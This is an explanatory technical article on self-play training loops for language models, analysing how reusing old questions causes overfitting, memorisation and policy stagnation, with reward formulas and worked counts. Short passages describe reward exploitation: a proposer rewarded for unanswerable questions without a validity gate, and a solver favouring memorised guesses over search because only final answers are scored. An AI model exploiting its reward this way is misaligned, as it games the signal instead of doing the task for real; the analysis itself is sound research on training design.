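# Overfitting and policy stagnation in self-improving training loops that reuse previously generated data

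## How a self-improving loop works and why it reuses old questions

A self-improving loop trains an AI model on tasks or answers that it, or an earlier version of it, generated. Most work on such loops concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. People normally write the questions used to train these models, and often the answers too, which is slow and expensive when the questions need experts. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason to seek an alternative: once a model approaches human ability in some domain, human feedback may carry too little information to improve it further. The paper defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuing human annotation, though checking programs and other models may take part. Later rounds build on the output of earlier ones, so the process always involves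 some reuse.

In one widespread design, a proposer writes questions and a solver learns to answer them. Usually a single model fills both roles under different prompts, so an update for one role also changes the other. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way on programming puzzles the model wrote itself, and its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to general instructions, and *SearchMaster* (2026) applies it to agents that search a document collection.

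### One training step

Search agents are a convenient example because their questions are easy to read. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. Each step begins with a batch of known answers from a list of 50,000. For the answer "Castle Drogo", the proposer ran several searches, then wrote a question about a 20th-century castle in Devon whose architect created the garden at Hestercombe House with Gertrude Jekyll.

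The training program then checks each proposed question. Simple rules first filter out any proposal that is empty or very short, contains the answer, or was written without any search. A language model then tries to answer the question from the documents that the proposer found, mixed with four unrelated ones. If it fails, the program discards the question. Only questions that pass this check, called the gate, may enter the pool, which stores earlier questions. Without the gate, the proposer could write questions with no correct answer, because its reward rises when the solver fails.

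The solver then attempts each surviving question several times, now doing its own searching. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and Lu and colleagues used five per question. A judge model compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The share of correct rollouts is the pass rate. The training program uses these scores to compute a reward for each role, then adjusts the model's weights and stores the question and its reference answer in the pool.

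Other loops follow much the same order with different checks. Absolute Zero runs each proposed program twice in Python and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test. It uses eight fresh rollouts to set the proposer's reward and a group of 16 to train the solver. Where no program or document can supply the right answer, a loop can train on the model's own answer, often chosen by majority vote, as if it were correct. Such an answer is called a pseudo-label.

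### Rewards and updates

The loop updates the model through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more or less likely according to the reward they earn. The model's policy is its current tendency to produce some outputs rather than others. The simplest method used in these loops is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It finds the change in the weights that would make an output more probable and scales that change by the output's reward, so an output with zero reward leaves the weights unchanged.

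Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, scores each output against others for the same question. The solver answers a question n times and earns rewards r₁ to rₙ. The advantage of rollout i, which takes the place of the raw reward in the update, is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

Training makes rollouts that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. PPO, an older method, needed a second model of similar size to supply the baseline. GRPO uses the group average instead, which takes less compute. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Lu and colleagues leave out this division, as do Kuba and colleagues. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that GRPO without the division is REINFORCE with a baseline, up to a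 constant factor.

For the proposer the sign flips. If p is the solver's pass rate on a question, the proposer's reward for that question is

R = 1 − p

Both Lu and colleagues and Pu and colleagues use this rule. Zhao and colleagues change it at the two ends:

R = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and R = 1 − p otherwise

The reason for the change is that a question the solver never answers correctly may be far too hard, or broken, and in either case leaves the solver no successful attempt to build on. With five rollouts a question has six possible outcomes:

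| Correct rollouts | Pass rate | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout | Proposer's reward, plain rule | Proposer's reward, zero at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

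Suppose the solver finds Castle Drogo in two of its five attempts. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4, which sum to zero across the group, and the proposer's reward is 0.6 under either rule. If the solver gets all five right some steps later, every advantage is 0 and so is the proposer's reward, and neither role learns from the question under the updates that Lu and colleagues use. If all five attempts fail, the solver again learns nothing, but the plain rule gives the proposer its highest possible reward.

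A group of rollouts is uniform if they all earn the same reward. Bay and Yearick give the probability that a group of n rollouts is uniform as pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ, where p now stands for the solver's true chance of success. For five rollouts, this is about 6 percent when p is 0.5 and 59 percent when p is 0.9. From the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, they calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be uniform.

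Loops lose their training signal under different conditions. Absolute Zero takes one training rollout per question and compares its reward with the average over all questions of the same task type, so a question that the solver always gets right can still produce an update. It uses eight further rollouts to estimate the pass rate. Kuba and colleagues compare each question's difficulty with the average for its batch, so the proposer gets no signal when all the questions in a batch are equally hard.

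Zhao and colleagues say their rule favours moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to a question that the solver gets right only once. With eight rollouts, that question earns 0.875, while one the solver gets right half the time earns 0.5. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) used the same system to test a reward that peaks at a pass rate of one half. Final validation accuracy fell by 2 percent, so the mismatch may do little harm.

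### Why batches run short

Many proposals never reach the solver. In Search Self-play, the share that passed the check rose from close to zero at the start of training to about 50 percent at the end. The training batch has 256 slots, so one round of 256 proposals leaves nearly all the slots empty early in training and about 128 empty at the end. With so few questions in a batch, rewards become sparse and training can become unstable. Part of the shortage is deliberate, because Lu and colleagues made the check strict to keep bad questions out and accepted that it would also reject some good ones.

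One remedy is to keep generating questions until the batch is full. This is slow, because each proposal takes several rounds of searching and then a check that it is usable. As a rough indication, when Lu and colleagues had the proposer write five questions per answer instead of one in a separate test, generation time rose from 83 to 504 seconds per step, which presumably includes the solver's attempts at the extra questions.

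Filling the gaps from the pool takes much less computation than generating new questions, because the stored questions have already passed the check and come with reference answers, so the solver only has to attempt them. Lu and colleagues compared several ways of filling the batch and warned that unlimited reuse risks "solver overfitting and proposer policy stagnation".

Absolute Zero reuses old tasks more broadly. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one part hidden. In deduction the solver predicts the output, in abduction it finds an input that produces the given output, and in induction it writes the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The system keeps past tasks in a store called a task buffer and uses them in three ways.

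Before the proposer writes a deduction or abduction task, the system gives it six randomly chosen past tasks as examples and an instruction to produce something different. When Zhao and colleagues removed the examples, the average mathematics score fell from 38.4 to 33.1 and the coding score from 55.2 to 54.4. Stored tasks also supply the programs for induction tasks. The system takes a program from a stored task, and the proposer writes new inputs and a short description for it. If a batch has too few valid new tasks of some type, the system fills the gap with stored tasks of that type, drawn uniformly at random.

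An old question comes back to the solver unchanged only as filler. The six examples influence what the proposer writes next, and an old program with new inputs is at least partly a new question. The buffer accepts every valid task, even if it earned the proposer no reward, so it includes tasks that the solver always or never solves.

A loop can reuse old questions even when it has enough new ones to fill a batch. Pu and colleagues draw every solver batch from the whole pool, with a preference for recent questions. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a loop for mathematical optimisation problems with a capped store, which supplies both examples for the proposer and training questions for the solver. When batches come from the whole pool, the sampling rule sets the amount of reuse, whereas in loops that use old questions only as filler, the amount depends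 on how often proposals fail and drops as the proposer improves.

### What exactly comes back

"Reusing data" can mean three different things, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

The loops of Lu and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues give the solver old questions again and reward it for matching the same reference answers. The current solver makes new rollouts for each question, and its old attempts aren't used, so the pass rate is up to date.

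A loop can also store the solver's earlier rollouts and train on them again, which saves the compute needed to generate new ones. But these answers come from an older policy and may include mistakes that the current solver no longer makes. Their staleness is the number of training steps since the model generated them. GRPO partially corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and limiting how far that ratio can push the update. The correction works better for answers that are a few updates old than for answers from much earlier in the run.

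Finally, the model's text can serve as supervised training data. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a stored text given its question, by minimising

L = −log π(text | question)

where π is the probability that the model assigns. Nothing in this formula compares a good answer with a bad one, so everything depends on which texts go in. Research on model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity when generative models train on model output generation after generation, bears most directly on this kind of reuse.

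*DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. One version used answers from the starting model, and the other used answers from the current model as training went on. The two scored about the same early on, but later the version with fresh answers was clearly ahead on both benchmarks. Both versions took their questions from the same source, so the result is evidence about the effect of stale answers. The experiment did not test whether old questions do any harm when the model answers them afresh.

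### Overfitting, memorisation and policy stagnation

A solver overfits the pool when its gains on the pool's questions do not carry over to new ones. The usual sign is that the reward on the training questions (the in-loop reward) keeps rising while accuracy on held-out tests stalls or falls. Zhao and colleagues thought overfitting was less likely in their system than with a fixed dataset because the proposer keeps writing new tasks. That is reasonable for the new tasks in a batch, but less so for the old tasks used as filler.

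Memorisation is narrower than overfitting. A solver has memorised a question if it reproduces the answer without working through the steps that lead to it, and so fails when some detail of the question changes. It might answer "Castle Drogo" whenever Hestercombe House comes up, even if the question asks for a different building by the same architect. A solver could also overfit without memorising any answers, by learning habits that suit the pool's most common topics and phrasing but work less well elsewhere.

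Policy stagnation can affect either role. The role's behaviour stops improving because its better outputs no longer earn more reward than its worse ones, or because it gets too few useful updates. Under the plain rule with REINFORCE, a proposer whose questions the solver always answers correctly earns zero reward for all of them and has nothing to learn from.

Memorisation and stagnation can occur separately. A solver may repeat memorised answers to the old questions in its batches while the proposer still earns varied rewards for new questions and keeps improving. The loop can also stall without memorisation. If the solver has learned a general method that handles everything the current proposer writes, the proposer's rewards are all zero, even if the solver has never seen a question twice.

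## What happened when old questions were reused without limit

Lu and colleagues based their warning about unlimited reuse on a comparison of four training runs. All four started from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The runs differed in how the training program replaced rejected proposals in each batch of 256.

With dummy padding, the program filled each empty slot with a placeholder question, from which the model learned nothing. With fresh resampling, the proposer kept writing until the batch held 256 valid new questions. With unlimited reuse, the program kept every valid question since the start of the run in the pool and sampled from it to fill empty slots. The periodic reset worked the same way, except that the program emptied the pool every 10 steps.

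### Unlimited reuse still beat no reuse

Lu and colleagues tested each trained model on seven public sets of questions. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA mostly ask for single facts, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle require the model to combine facts from several documents. The tests used 500 random questions from each set except Bamboogle, which has only 125. The model answered each question once, with up to ten rounds of searching, and a larger model judged whether the answer matched the reference. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

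| Benchmark | Untrained model | Dummy padding | Fresh resampling | Unlimited reuse | Periodic reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.0 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 51.2 | 54.2 |
| TriviaQA | 33.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 73.6 |
| PopQA | 25.0 | 49.6 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 56.0 |
| HotpotQA | 18.0 | 40.8 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 52.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 10.8 | 22.6 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| MuSiQue | 11.0 | 19.0 | 17.6 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
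| Bamboogle | 26.4 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| Average | 22.3 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 48.7 |

Unlimited reuse came second to the reset, beating fresh resampling by 2.0 points and dummy padding by 3.0, and the model's average score about doubled from its starting value. So the overfitting that Lu and colleagues describe appears here as a smaller gain than the reset's. The model may have peaked earlier and then declined, but the comparison includes only final scores.

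The reset led on every benchmark except Bamboogle, where unlimited reuse scored 48.0 against 47.2, a difference of one question out of 125. Bamboogle also accounts for a good part of unlimited reuse's lead over resampling. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks to 1.4 points. Dummy padding did better than unlimited reuse on TriviaQA, PopQA and MuSiQue.

Fresh resampling scored only 0.9 points higher than dummy padding, which is surprising because it probably gave the solver at least twice as many usable questions per step. In the main run, at most about half of the proposals were valid. Lu and colleagues attribute padding's low score to sparse rewards, but judging by this small gap, a shortage of questions did not by itself lower the score much.

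### How far to trust the differences

Lu and colleagues report one result per method, with no repeated runs, random seeds or margins of error, so readers can't tell how much the averages would change if training were repeated with a different seed. They say their runs lasted between 150 and 200 steps but don't give a length for each of the four.

If the four sets of answers were independent samples, the limited number of test questions would give the difference between two averages a standard error of about 1.4 points. The reset's 4.3-point lead over unlimited reuse would then be about three standard errors, and the lead of unlimited reuse over resampling would be about one and a half. The gap between padding and resampling could easily be chance. The four models presumably answered the same test questions, which would make the actual standard error smaller, but differences between training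 runs add uncertainty that this estimate leaves out.

Later work has not settled the matter. Lu and colleagues published the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, and Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used Search Self-play as a baseline for their own method in *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution*. Their seven scores for Search Self-play on Qwen2.5-7B-Base are identical to the published scores for the reset, so they almost certainly copied them. They also report results for two models that the original paper did not include. Search Self-play raised the average score from 45.3 to 53.9 on Qwen3-4B and from 46.1 to 55.2 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These results support the training method as a whole, but they do not compare ways of filling the batch.

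### The explanation that Lu and colleagues give

Lu and colleagues think that unlimited reuse held the model back in two ways. The solver trained on the same questions too many times and overfitted to the pool, and the proposer's learning signal shrank because the solver had mastered the old questions. In their view, resetting the pool gives the solver enough time to learn from each question but removes the question before further reuse does harm. They add that emptying the pool forces the proposer to keep writing new questions.

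The first half of this is plausible. When a solver was trained against a fixed proposer, its training reward rose to nearly 0.9 while its scores on two benchmarks first rose and then fell. But that run differed from the unlimited-reuse run in its proposer, which never improved, as well as in its question pool. For the four-way comparison itself, the paper doesn't report how often questions were reused. It also doesn't report pass rates on old and new questions, which would show whether the solver did better on questions it had already practised than on similar new ones.

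The point about an empty pool does not fit the algorithm well. The program requests 256 questions from the proposer at every step, whether the pool is full or empty, and the proposer's reward has no term for novelty. Emptying the pool changes what the solver practises on, but it does not make the proposer write more questions or reward it for writing different ones.

The second half of the explanation depends on whether a question from the pool updates the proposer as well as the solver. The published algorithm covers only new questions, each of which updates the proposer once. The remark about the proposer's shrinking signal makes most sense if old questions update the proposer too. But in a run that penalized the proposer 0.1 for each rejected proposal, its average reward fell to about −0.1, which could hardly happen if that average included old questions, whose rewards are never negative.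 The instructions that Lu and colleagues released with their code list the batch size, the number of rollouts and two possible rewards for the proposer, but do not mention the pool.

Anyone who wants to apply the result needs to know whether the old questions update the proposer. Suppose they make up three quarters of a batch. If they update the proposer, most of its training signal comes from questions it wrote many steps earlier, which give it almost no reward once the solver can answer them. If they don't, the pool can affect the proposer only by making the solver better or worse at the new questions.

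### Counting the repeats

If too many repeats caused the shortfall, questions should have come back more often under unlimited reuse than under the reset. A rough calculation can test this. It needs some assumptions, which are illustrative and do not come from Lu and colleagues:

- The run lasts 200 steps, and each step yields 64 new valid questions, a quarter of the batch.
- The program fills the other 192 slots by drawing from the pool, with every question equally likely.
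- The pool already includes the new questions from the current step.
- With resets, the program empties the pool after every tenth step.

Over the whole run, the program fills 192 × 200 = 38,400 slots with old questions, and the proposer writes 64 × 200 = 12,800 valid questions, so each question comes back three times on average after its first use. Resets do not change this average.

The repeats are spread differently, however. At step t the unlimited pool holds 64t questions, and the program makes 192 draws from it. Each question in the pool can expect 192 / 64t = 3/t of those draws. A question written at step s stays in the pool until the end of the run, so its expected number of replays is

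3/s + 3/(s + 1) + … + 3/200 = 3 × (H(200) − H(s − 1))

where H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and H(0) is 0. H(200) is about 5.88, which gives about 17.6 replays for a question from the first step. With resets the same formula applies within each block of ten steps, with 10 in place of 200 and s counted from the last reset. H(10) is about 2.93, so a question written just after a reset comes back about 8.8 times, and one written just before the next reset about 0.3 times.

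| | Unlimited reuse | Reset every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average replays per question | 3 | 3 |
| Replays of a question from step 1 | 17.6 | 8.8 |
| Replays of a question from step 100 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Replays of a question from step 101 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Replays of a question from step 200 | 0.015 | 0.3 |
| Average age of the pool's questions at step 200, in steps | 99.5 | 4.5 |

The typical question gets about the same number of repeats under both rules, with a median of 2.1 under unlimited reuse and 2.2 with resets. But unlimited reuse repeats a small group of early questions more often. Questions from the first ten steps make up 5 percent of all questions but take about 20 percent of the slots that the program fills from the pool. Under unlimited reuse, only questions from the first 11 steps come back more often than the most repeated questions do with resets.

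The run with resets scored higher than the run with unlimited reuse, even though resets made all later questions repeat much more quickly. Under unlimited reuse, a question written at step 101 competes with thousands of older ones and comes back about 0.3 times in its first ten steps. In the run with resets, step 101 falls just after a reset, and a question written then comes back 8.8 times in the same period, including three times within the batch in which it first appears.

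If new questions arrive at the same rate, a reset changes the age of the questions and how unevenly they are repeated, but not the average number of repeats. The 4.3-point difference may come from heavy repetition of the earliest questions, the age of the pool, or both.

### When the share of valid questions rises

The constant 64 new questions per step is a simplification, because the share of valid questions rose during the main run. If it rose in a straight line from zero to 50 percent over 200 steps, step t would yield 0.64t new questions, from almost none at the start to 128 at the end. The total would be about 12,900, so the average question would still be reused about three times.

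The earliest questions would come back far more often, though. In the first ten steps, the proposer would write only about 35 valid questions for 2,560 slots, so each would come back about 72 times by step 10 under either rule. A reset then removes them. Unlimited reuse would replay each one about 63 more times, mostly before step 50, for a total of about 135. With five rollouts per appearance, the solver would attempt each of these questions nearly 700 times.

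Repetition becomes a more likely cause under these assumptions, since an untrained proposer wrote those 35 questions and the solver has many chances to memorise the answers. But after step 10 they take up only about 6 percent of the slots that the program fills from the pool, so they seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two runs. The exact counts also depend heavily on how close to zero the share of valid questions was at the start, and the assumption that this share followed a straight line is only a guess.

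More of the questions arrive late in the run, so the average question in the unlimited pool at step 200 would be about 66 steps old rather than 100. With resets, it would still be between four and five steps old.

These figures all assume that the proposer produces valid questions equally fast under both rules, which may not be true. With v new questions per step, the average number of replays is 256/v − 1. If a weaker proposer in the unlimited-reuse run produced only 32 per step, the average would be seven instead of three. Unlimited reuse would then involve more repetition overall, but partly because the proposer had failed to improve. Separate figures for the share of valid questions in each run would settle this, but the comparison does not include them.

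### Repetition and staleness

Repetition is the number of times the solver has trained on a question, and staleness is the question's age in steps. Both grow over a run with an unlimited pool, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other. But an individual question can have much of one and little of the other. A question from step 100 might be reused only once, at step 190, when it is stale but not very repeated, while a question from just after a reset might be reused eight times before it is more than nine steps old.

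Repeating questions can do harm by letting the solver memorise answers, but stale questions can do harm even without memorisation. In the main run, Lu and colleagues had another model rate the difficulty of the proposer's questions from 1 to 5. The ratings rose during training, while the mix of topics stayed about the same. Early questions are therefore likely to be too easy for the later solver. It may answer them correctly every time because it has become better at searching, and then it learns nothing more from them.

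The size of this effect depends on the pass rates. Suppose the solver's chance of success is 0.5 on recent questions and 0.9 on old ones. By Bay and Yearick's formula for uniform groups, about 12 of the 192 slots filled from the pool would be wasted if they held recent questions, and about 113 if they held old ones. Stale questions would thus act partly like dummy padding, except that the solver spends time on every wasted slot. This would explain why the result for unlimited reuse was between those for padding and the reset.

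The comparison is some evidence that repeating recent questions does little harm, because the reset run had many repeats and scored 6.3 points more than fresh resampling, which had none. Lu and colleagues believe the repeats helped the solver learn more from each question. That may be right, but fresh resampling also changes the proposer's training. A batch of 256 new questions gives the proposer several times as many scored attempts per step as a batch with 64. Because the proposer earns more when the solver fails, it may then have moved faster towards questions that were too hard to be useful. Either difference could explain fresh resampling's lower score.

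### Runs that would separate the two

A useful experiment would be to keep the unlimited pool but retire each question after nine replays, roughly the highest number expected with resets. If 64 new questions arrive at each step, the limit would mainly affect questions from the first 11 steps and would hardly change the pool's average age. A score near 48.7 would mean that heavy repetition of early questions had caused the damage, while a score near 44.4 would point to staleness.

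An experiment could also test staleness without repeating any questions. The program could fill the empty slots at step 150 with questions that a proposer wrote around step 50 of a separate run, and use each only once. The solver would not have trained on these questions before, so memorising them could not explain a poor result. A comparison run would instead use questions from around step 150 of the separate run.

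The program could test repetition without staleness by keeping the reset every 10 steps but training the solver on only 16 new questions per step. The average number of replays would rise from 3 to 15, and no question would be more than nine steps old. The solver would still attempt the proposer's other valid questions, without training on them, so that the proposer received its usual rewards. A lower score would be imperfect evidence that repetition is harmful, because the solver would also train on a quarter as many different questions.

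Two more experiments with unlimited reuse, one that updates the proposer on old questions and one that doesn't, would show how much of the problem comes from the proposer. Each setting needs several runs with different seeds, because some of the published differences are only a point or two.

A less demanding option is to repeat the unlimited-reuse run and record the age, number of earlier uses and pass rate of every question the program draws. Because it draws at random, questions of the same age will be repeated different numbers of times. Of those written at step 100, for instance, about one in eight would never be drawn again by step 200, while about one in sixteen would be drawn again five times or more. At the end of the run, the solver could attempt all of them again, without training. If it did clearly better on the ones it had practised most, repetition would be the reason, because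 the questions were equally old and chance alone decided which ones were drawn again. This would measure how much the solver had learned about particular questions, but only held-out tests could show whether that had reduced its general skill.

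## How the solver comes to fit the pool, and how many repeats it takes

By the rough counts above, unlimited reuse could repeat the earliest questions between 18 and about 135 times. Whether that is enough for the solver to memorise them depends on how each repeat changes the model. The effect is easiest to see in supervised training, where every repeat pushes the model towards exactly the same text. In a reinforcement learning loop, the solver writes new answers each time, so memorisation works differently and is probably slower.

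### What one repeat does in supervised training

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "petting your" as an example. In the paper's training text, "dog" follows this phrase once and "cat" never does, but both follow it in the held-out test text.

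Training on "petting your dog" raises the score of "dog" by η(1 − s), where η is the step size and s is the current probability of "dog". It lowers the score of every other token by η times that token's own probability. If u is the probability of "cat", the odds of "dog" against "cat" after one update are

s′ / u′ = (s / u) × exp(η(1 − s + u))

The exponent is positive as long as s is below 1, so every repeat increases the odds. Yu and colleagues call this crowding-out.

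Suppose the model starts by giving "dog" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.25, and some third word the remaining 0.25, and the step size is 1. The exponent is then 0.75, and the odds rise from 2 to about 4.2. Further repeats continue the trend:

| Repeats | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "cat" | Odds | Loss when "cat" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 4.2 | 1.83 |
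| 2 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 6.9 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 9.6 | 2.45 |

The loss is again the negative log-probability of the correct token. With each repeat, it falls on the training text, where "dog" is always correct, and rises on new text wherever "cat" is correct. "Cat" is also a good continuation, but the training text happened not to include it.

This calculation treats each phrase as if it had its own scores. In an ordinary model all phrases share the same weights, so training on "walking your cat" can also make "cat" more likely after "petting your". Other examples therefore counteract crowding-out, and how much a model memorises depends on how strongly they do so.

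### A model with almost no counterweight

Yu and colleagues came across a design that largely removes the counterweight. They had set an AI agent to improve a small language model, and the agent added an n-gram memory, a table with an entry for each recent pair or triple of tokens, which the model looks up when it predicts the next token. Once the training program had used all its text and started again, the loss on training text kept falling while the loss on held-out text levelled off or rose.

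They then reproduced the effect in a simpler model with eight layers, trained on about 50 million tokens. One pass through the text took 337 steps, and the main run lasted 2,000 steps, or nearly six passes. The gap between held-out and training loss jumped each time a new pass began, but these jumps account for only about 28 percent of the gap's growth over passes two to six. The rest built up within the passes.

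At step 2,000 the gap was 5.68 with the memory and 0.23 without it. The held-out loss was about 6.95 with the memory and 3.34 without, so the model with the memory typically gave the correct next token a probability about 37 times lower.

The memory has this effect because it lets the model fit each phrase almost independently. Yu and colleagues measured the loss on continuations that had never followed their phrase in training. Between the end of the first pass and the end of the third, this loss rose from 7.5 to 9.0 with the memory but fell from 6.9 to 5.6 in the ordinary model without it.

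In another test, they stopped training the model to predict what follows a random 2 percent of three-token phrases and trained on the rest as usual. Over the second pass, the gap for those phrases grew by 0.007, compared with 1.018 in normal training, so nearly all the damage at a phrase came from repeats of that same phrase. Rare phrases were affected most, and switching the memory off for phrases that occur eight times or fewer removed about 72 percent of the extra gap at step 1,000.

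The ordinary model also overfitted, but slowly. Its held-out loss was lowest after seven passes, at 3.31, and had risen to 3.56 after twenty.

These figures show the effect near its strongest, because Yu and colleagues chose settings that would produce a clear gap in a short run, including a learning rate for the memory 128 times that of the rest of the model. Most of their results come from a single random seed. But n-gram memories are also used outside such experiments. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from 2026, has a large one, and a loop built on such a model might memorise sooner than experiments on models without one suggest.

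Their test for reinforcement learning is less informative because the model never attempted a problem or earned a reward. It was supervised training on fixed text. They took 7,500 competition mathematics problems, added the reference answer to each, and trained a model with an n-gram memory on most of the resulting text for about 43 passes. The gap reached 0.51, or 0.43 when they froze the memory. This result may apply to loops that fine-tune on stored answers, but not to loops in which the solver generates new answers to old questions.

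### How many passes supervised training tolerates

Yu and colleagues also review earlier work on repetition, in which the limits vary considerably. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as new text, but the benefit drops quickly after that. However, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) successfully fine-tuned the LIMA model on 1,000 examples for 15 passes.

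Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, get worse after fewer repeats than models that use all of them. Whether repetition appears to harm a model also depends on the test. When Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a small dataset until the training loss was close to zero, the held-out loss got worse but the models wrote better long texts.

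None of these results concerns a model's own answers. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, tested that case. Each model wrote several solutions to mathematics questions with known answers, and the researchers kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them. They then compared its accuracy before and after, both on the kind of question it had trained on and on other sets. The changes, in percentage points, were:

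| Model | GSM8K (same kind as the training questions) | SAT Math | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +9.3 | −18.8 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | +5.3 | −15.6 | −9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −4.5 | −25.0 | −4.1 |

Two of the three models improved on familiar questions, and all three got worse on unfamiliar ones. Yuan and colleagues call such models superficial self-improved reasoners and attribute the pattern to memorisation. Their evidence is that fine-tuning changed the middle layers most, while the early and late layers mattered most for mathematics.

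That evidence is indirect, since a layer can change a lot without storing answers. Memorisation alone would also have left scores on unrelated questions roughly unchanged, but they fell a long way, which looks more like the models forgetting abilities they started with. When Yuan and colleagues blended the weights of the fine-tuned Llama2-7B with those of the original model, the losses disappeared and the gain on GSM8K remained. This also suggests that the model had simply moved too far from its starting point.

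Training on a small amount of real data produced a similar pattern of weight changes, so the cause may be the small size of the dataset as much as the use of model-generated data. The experiment did not vary the number of repeats, so it cannot give a limit, but it shows that a loop can look successful on questions like those in its pool while the model gets worse at others.

### What changes when the solver answers afresh

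When a loop reuses only the question, the solver has no fixed text to copy. Two correct attempts may reach the answer in different ways, and training makes both more likely.

Supervised training keeps raising the probability of the stored wording until it is close to 1. With group-relative rewards, a question stops changing the model once every attempt succeeds, whatever the wording. Baroian and Berger (2026) show in *Prompt Replay*, a method for reusing questions in reinforcement learning, that the expected squared size of a question's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. That product is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. At a pass rate of 0.99, five rollouts all receive the same reward about 95 percent of the time.

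Repeating a question the solver has mastered therefore does little harm, but it wastes a slot, as do the stale questions discussed earlier. This waste may be the first problem that reuse causes, well before the solver starts to lose general skill.

How quickly the push fades also depends on the version of GRPO. If four of five attempts succeed, the failed one gets an advantage of −2 in the original version, which divides by the standard deviation, and −0.8 without that division. The original version therefore pushes harder on questions that the solver has nearly mastered.

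### How a solver can still memorise

The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as careful work. Suppose that, on the Castle Drogo question, the solver carries out the full chain of searches in 90 percent of its attempts and gets the right answer half the time. In the other 10 percent it guesses Castle Drogo as soon as it reads "20th-century castle in Devon", and is always right. Its pass rate is

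0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

The guess earns 0.45 more than this average and the full search earns 0.05 less. Training on this question therefore makes guessing more likely and searching less likely, even though searching helps with new questions. A single appearance makes little difference, but the effect adds up if the program keeps drawing the question. A new question about a different castle in Devon would penalise the guess, so new questions counteract the effect in the same way that other phrases do in supervised training.

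The solver can memorise an answer only after producing it at least once. If it gets the right answer in one of every 100 attempts, a group of five attempts has about a 5 percent chance of including a success. If the question appears 18 times, the chance rises to about 60 percent. The successful attempt then gets an advantage of 0.8, and training makes whatever led to it more likely. Repetition can therefore turn a question that is too hard for the solver into one it answers from memory.

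Repeating a question does more harm when its reference answer is wrong, because the solver can raise its reward only by learning to give that wrong answer. If the answer is a pseudo-label chosen by majority vote, the solver doesn't need a lucky guess to find it, because it is already the solver's most common answer. Each repeat strengthens the error until every attempt in the group gives the same answer. In the training record, the question then looks the same as one the solver has learned to answer correctly.

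### Signs of overfitting in Search Self-play

The most direct sign of overfitting in this kind of loop comes from Lu and colleagues' fixed-proposer run, mentioned earlier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's in-loop reward neared 0.9, while its scores on Natural Questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA rose and then fell.

The final average over all seven benchmarks was 44.2, compared with 41.5 before training and 49.5 when both roles learned. PopQA finished 10.2 points above its starting score, Natural Questions 1.0 above, and 2WikiMultiHopQA 0.2 below.

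Lu and colleagues say the decline occurred because the solver mastered an unchanging range of tasks and began to overfit. This can happen without repeated questions, because a fixed proposer can still write new ones. The program draws 256 answers per step from a list of 50,000, so even in 200 steps it would draw each answer only about once on average. The pool would supply some questions again, but the solver probably adapted mainly to the topics and phrasing the proposer used most, and a limit on repeats would not prevent that.

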